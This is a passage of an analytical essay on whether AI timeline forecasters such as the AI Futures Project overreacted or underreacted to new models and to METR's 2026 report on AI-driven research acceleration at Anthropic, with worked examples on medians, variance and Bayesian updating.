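Many AI forecasts predict when something will arrive. A forecaster might change her expected year from 2032 to 2029, then to 2031, then to 2028. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no sequence of expected values is suspicious unless we know something about how uncertain the forecaster was, which a published year alone doesn't show. The squares of her revisions add up to 9 + 4 + 9, or 22. For a rational forecaster, this sum should on average equal the fall in the variance of her beliefs. If her standard deviation fell from six years to four, her variance fell by 20 and her revisions are unremarkable. If it stayed at three years, her revisions are suspiciously large because she became no more certain.

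The result also applies only to averages, and forecasters often give medians instead, partly because an event that might never happen has no average date. A rational forecaster's median can move predictably. Suppose a milestone has a 51% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 49% chance of arriving in 2050, and we will learn which next year. The median is now 2030. Next year it will either stay there or jump to 2050, so on average it will shift later by almost ten years.

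We can't measure a forecast's error until the milestone arrives, but scoring only the milestones that have already arrived biases the result. If someone makes well-calibrated forecasts for 100 milestones, the first to arrive will mostly be those that came sooner than he expected. Scoring only those would make him seem to have underestimated AI progress.

Definitions can also change between forecasts. Even the date when an AI system first scores above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness. It happened on 3 September 2026 with the Provider Adapter, but Astra was still 27 points short with the Standard harness. "AGI" is much vaguer. TNW reports that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score, while ARC Prize declined to call the same model AGI. A forecaster who used OpenAI's definition in September and ARC Prize's in October would move her AGI date later without changing her mind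 about what any AI system can do, and her record would appear to show a reversal.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by asking for the probability of a precisely defined event by a fixed date, and repeating the question at regular intervals. But precise questions are usually narrow. People may forecast the next ARC-AGI-3 score well and still overreact when they use that score to predict the future of office work.

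## Whether AI forecasters have overreacted or underreacted

Some critics think AI forecasters overreact to impressive test results and forget how unreliable AI still is at ordinary work. Others think forecasters were slow to believe the signs of rapid progress they had been seeing for months. The AI Futures Project, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group, is a good case for comparing these complaints because it publishes its forecasts and revises them every few months. Between December 2025 and November 2026, its forecast dates for advanced AI moved later, then earlier, then slightly earlier, and finally much earlier.

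### How the forecasts moved

The record starts with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. AI passes the human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neural science at New York University, called the scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. Even if he is right about where AI is heading, that wouldn't show that anyone overreacted. To find overreaction, we have to look at how forecasts change, because a forecaster can believe in a date that is far too early for ten years without reacting to any news.

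Headlines are not enough to judge whether AI forecasters have overreacted or underreacted, because they can confuse a forecast's most likely year with its median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The two measures can be years apart. For example, someone who gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 45% after that has a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2030. When HotNews.ro reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, it compared a median with a most likely year, which made the change look bigger than it was.

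The group has also used several milestones:

- An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if the alternative to giving up AI for software engineering were laying off all its human software engineers.
- A superhuman coder, the milestone from the time of *AI 2027*, is similar but somewhat more capable.
- A superhuman AI researcher does for research roughly what the automated coder does for programming.
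- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

In December 2025 the group released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the change in large part to the assumption that AI would speed up AI research less than previously assumed before coding was fully automated.

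The forecasters' dates moved less than the model's because they hadn't fully trusted the old model. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). His median for the slightly easier automated coder was early 2032 until April 2026, when he moved it to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's change.

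| Forecasts as of | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The second and third rows can't be compared directly, because replacing researchers is harder than replacing programmers. The group also clarified in August that its forecasts now describe what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as was technically feasible. Some members had already assumed this, but the group's documents had implied the opposite.

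By April 2026, Lifland's forecast had moved roughly two years later and then one and a half years earlier. A rational forecaster could make both changes, even though they look like overreaction. The squares of the changes add up to about 6, which would be normal, if the dates were averages, for someone whose standard deviation had fallen from 5 years to about 4.3. The dates are medians for slightly different milestones, so the calculation is rough, but it gives no reason to suspect overreaction. The first change also came with a new model of AI progress, and revising a model is different from exaggerating a piece of news.

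### Reactions to new AI models

Several people did change their minds after using or reading about new AI systems, which is closer to the situation diagnostic expectations is meant to describe. Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C* gives the example of Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that writes about careers and AI. Early in 2026 Wiblin concluded that AI development was in a slump. Within months he said he had been wrong and identified the turning point as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that had persuaded many programmers to trust AI agents with their work.

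Wiblin had not been alone in his pessimism. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had pushed their forecasts back over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. If they had pushed them back too far, diagnostic expectations would predict that the forecasts would return partway to their earlier dates even without good news. But there was plenty of good news, including fast growth in Anthropic's revenue, so we can't tell how much of the renewed optimism came from correcting an overreaction.

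The same problem affects the reaction to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that followed in the spring. Wiblin thought it made six months of progress in three. Twyman adds that progress later seemed to return to its earlier trend. A diagnostic forecaster would have become less optimistic as the excitement passed, but Twyman describes Wiblin's change of mind without dated probabilities, so we can't check whether it fits this pattern.

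Others were more careful from the start. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd wrote that the quick succession of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos felt like an acceleration. But he thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Someone who overweighted the most representative future would have found it hard to keep that explanation in mind. Todd is only one writer, though, so his caution is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

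The AI Futures Project's August forecasts contain a more precise example. The group estimated coding uplift, the factor by which AI was speeding up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. A simple version of the group's method assumes that the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches about 20, Kokotajlo's estimate for an automated coder.

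Surveys of Anthropic's employees put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The extra speed therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. However, Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term trend on an index of AI capabilities. The forecasters corrected for this by treating Mythos as though it had come out later, when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months.

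Kokotajlo then used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly. He also took current uplift to be 2 instead of the 4 in the latest survey. Going from an extra speed of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028 if each doubling takes five months, or about November 2027 if each takes three and a half. Choosing five months therefore moved the date back by six months in this simple version.

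The forecasters had good reasons to be cautious. Employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and an earlier METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought those figures were too low. But in this calculation the forecasters gave a striking new model less weight than the raw data implied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that forecasters always exaggerate such news. It also shows that herding can make forecasters underreact as well as overreact.

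Nothing similar is available for GPT-6 Astra, whose ARC-AGI-3 result came out on 3 September. The group published forecasts in August and then not again until November, so a jump that reversed between those dates would not appear in its published forecasts.

### What METR's report added

The November revision, the largest of all, followed a report rather than a capability demonstration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how fast Anthropic was making progress. It didn't show an AI system doing something new, and some of the most important models in its data were still unreleased. The theory applies to any news, so the response to the report is relevant, but only as indirect evidence about how people respond to demonstrations.

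METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and analysed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR estimated that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

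METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share to the extra 0.9 implies that AI by itself had raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

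When something that unlikely happens, a large revision is correct, but METR had only estimated the acceleration. Suppose you think there is a 4% chance that the true figure is 1.7 or more, and that METR would estimate about 1.7 in 60% of the cases where that is true and 10% of the cases where it is false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds go from 4:96 to 24:96, and you should now put the chance at 20%. You would put it at 56% with a θ of 0.91, and at 100% if you took METR's estimate as the truth.

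These figures are invented, but they show that forecasters can make the biggest overreaction in this situation just by forgetting that a measurement can be wrong, even without representativeness.

METR's measurement could easily be wrong. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI accounted for the same 80% of that extra 0.4, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.3, the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. METR suggested that the estimate for Anthropic may be higher than the one for all developers because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than other developers do.

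Anthropic redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Employees using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considers such self-reports difficult to interpret.

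Lifland and colleagues treated METR's figure with some caution. They qualified its implications with "if they're right" and compared several ways of estimating a date from it and other data. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to choose promising research ideas, gave July or September 2027. Extending the growth in employees' self-reported uplift gave mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.

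The forecasters also kept only the possible futures from their August model that matched METR's estimate. Half of those futures had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the forecasters also required that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth since May than in most of the remaining futures.

Discarding a model's simulated futures that don't match the evidence applies Bayes' rule directly, as long as the model and the evidence are both right. But when fewer than one in 25 of those futures match, a forecaster should also suspect the model. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no strong conclusions.

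The group also calculated that AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. As recently as August, it had judged that overall progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At one point it had estimated uplift at just 17% of what the scenario predicted, as the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out. Nobody can observe these speed-ups directly, so some of the swing probably comes from better or worse estimates instead of faster AI. A forecaster who attributed all of it to recent progress would overreact.

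### Whether forecasters should have seen it coming

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he made only minor changes to his views after the report because he had already made the major ones. Six weeks earlier, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had given an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the documentation for a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, had given an estimate of about 1.7. For someone who accepted the Haiku estimate, the report's headline figure was an increase from 1.7 to 1.9.

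Mowshowitz asks those who made large revisions, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" The question applies the rule that rational forecasters can't predict the direction of their own revisions. Suppose a forecaster expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2030. She thinks there is an 80% chance that METR will report a large acceleration, which would move her forecast to 2027, and a 20% chance that it won't, which would move it to 2031. The weighted average of those dates is late 2027, so if her forecast is an average, she should have moved it there before reading the report. Waiting for the report is a form of underreaction, even if she then lands on exactly the right date.

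Someone who made a large revision in November can reasonably defend it by pointing out that the report contained the scores of unreleased models, which outsiders couldn't have known. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed.

An outside check is also evidence in itself. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so a careful reader might have discounted its claims about its own progress. METR's confirmation gives that reader a reason to stop discounting them. Some doubt remains because METR depended on Anthropic for access and data. Mother Jones also reports that one of METR's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

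If forecasters were slow to catch up with the news, their revisions should tend to go in the same direction. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Three moves in one direction are weak evidence, because if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would match one time in four. The move just before them went the other way. Having several forecasters in one group doesn't make the evidence much stronger, because they read the same news and discuss it with each other.

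The surprise itself looks more like underreaction. In December 2025 the group lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and eleven months later METR estimated that the speed-up was already much larger than the group had thought likely. Greenblatt also underestimated the speed-up, and Mowshowitz says METR's own team did not foresee a substantial acceleration. But they may all have made the same reasonable mistake about one company, and if METR's estimate is too high, some of them may not have been mistaken.

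An older forecast missed by far more. Ajeya Cotra's estimate for "bio anchors", a method she used to forecast advanced AI, implied that better algorithms would make AI training about 30% more efficient each year. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 4 and the second by 243. This error isn't evidence of underreaction, because a forecaster can start from a poor estimate without ignoring later news. Cotra's estimate came mainly from one study of progress on a single task.

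### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the most detailed argument that forecasters have overreacted. Naam compares AI's performance on tests with its performance inside AI companies. On METR's tests, which measure tasks by how long they take a person, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of about four hours. But in the companies' own data, AI reaches that success rate only for research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure would be lower without Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

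Naam calculates that extending the test results to the latest models overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI. Part of this gap may arise because METR measures length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' researchers are ten times faster, the gap shrinks to a factor of three or four.

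That doesn't explain why the gap is growing. Naam writes that from June to October, the length of tasks that AI could do at OpenAI rose much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If so, forecasters who treat each new test score as equal progress in real work would be overreacting to the scores.

Overestimating what tests show would still be a different mistake from the one in diagnostic expectations. It would make forecasts too early all the time, even in months without news, when a diagnostic forecaster's error would fade. Naam's evidence also concerns the accuracy of forecasts, and he doesn't measure whether individual revisions were too large. The AI Futures Project had itself moved away from METR's time measure in August, when it gave coding uplift the most weight, partly because nobody knew what length of task an automated coder should be able to do.

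In November, OpenAI published its own study of how much AI was speeding up its research. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in the pace of progress, using a measure similar to METR's main one. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR was confident that growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also increase other inputs.

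These findings are good reasons to think METR's report warranted a smaller revision than it would have by itself. The report still warranted some revision, because the date of the first superhuman AI researcher depends on whichever company builds one first. If Anthropic really is progressing twice as fast as before, a slower pace at OpenAI doesn't delay that date by much.

### Three ways to read one revision

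Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. If 2030 was the correct median before METR's report and he reacted to the report with a θ of 0.91, his three-year revision would be 1.91 times the correct one. The correct revision would then be about 1.6 years, which puts the correct median around the middle of 2028, and his median should later move back toward 2030 by about 1.4 years even without bad news.

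But if 2030 was already out of date, the same revision could be entirely correct. It could also combine an earlier underreaction with an overreaction to the report. Suppose the correct median was 2029 before the report and 2028 after it. A diagnostic forecaster with a θ of 0.91 would overshoot 2028 by 0.91 years, moving to about 2027. One year of the revision would be a late correction, one year a justified reaction to the report, and almost one year an overreaction.

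| Explanation | Correct median before the report | Correct median after it | Next change if there is no more news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaction only | 2030 | Mid-2028 | 1.4 years later |
| Late correction only | 2028 | 2027 | None |
| Late correction and overreaction | 2029 | 2028 | 0.9 years later |

The three explanations make the same prediction for the forecast Lifland published in November, but different predictions for his next one. The November forecast came out five days after METR's report, too soon for a reversal. OpenAI's study, which came out since then, is a reason to move the date later, and the more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis may be a reason to move it earlier. If his median goes back to 2028 in the next forecast, we will need to know how much of the change was a response to OpenAI's study before we can count the rest as a reversal.

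The numbers are also too imprecise to rely on the calculation much. Both dates are rounded to the nearest year, so the actual revision could have been closer to two years or to four. The value of θ comes from bond forecasts. The formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but forecasts of arrival dates usually have a long tail of late dates. The median of such a forecast can move by years after a modest change in probabilities.

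The group's methods don't rule out any of the three explanations either. They gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, a range of about 1.4 years, which equals the largest reversal in the table. The latest date, based on employees' self-reported uplift, is also the correct median if Lifland only overreacted.

What happens in 2027 will be weak evidence of whether forecasters have overreacted or underreacted. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%. Suppose his figure is 45% and the AI Futures Project's is 60%. If no such system arrives by the end of 2027, he will have given that outcome a 55% chance and the group 40%, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in his favour.
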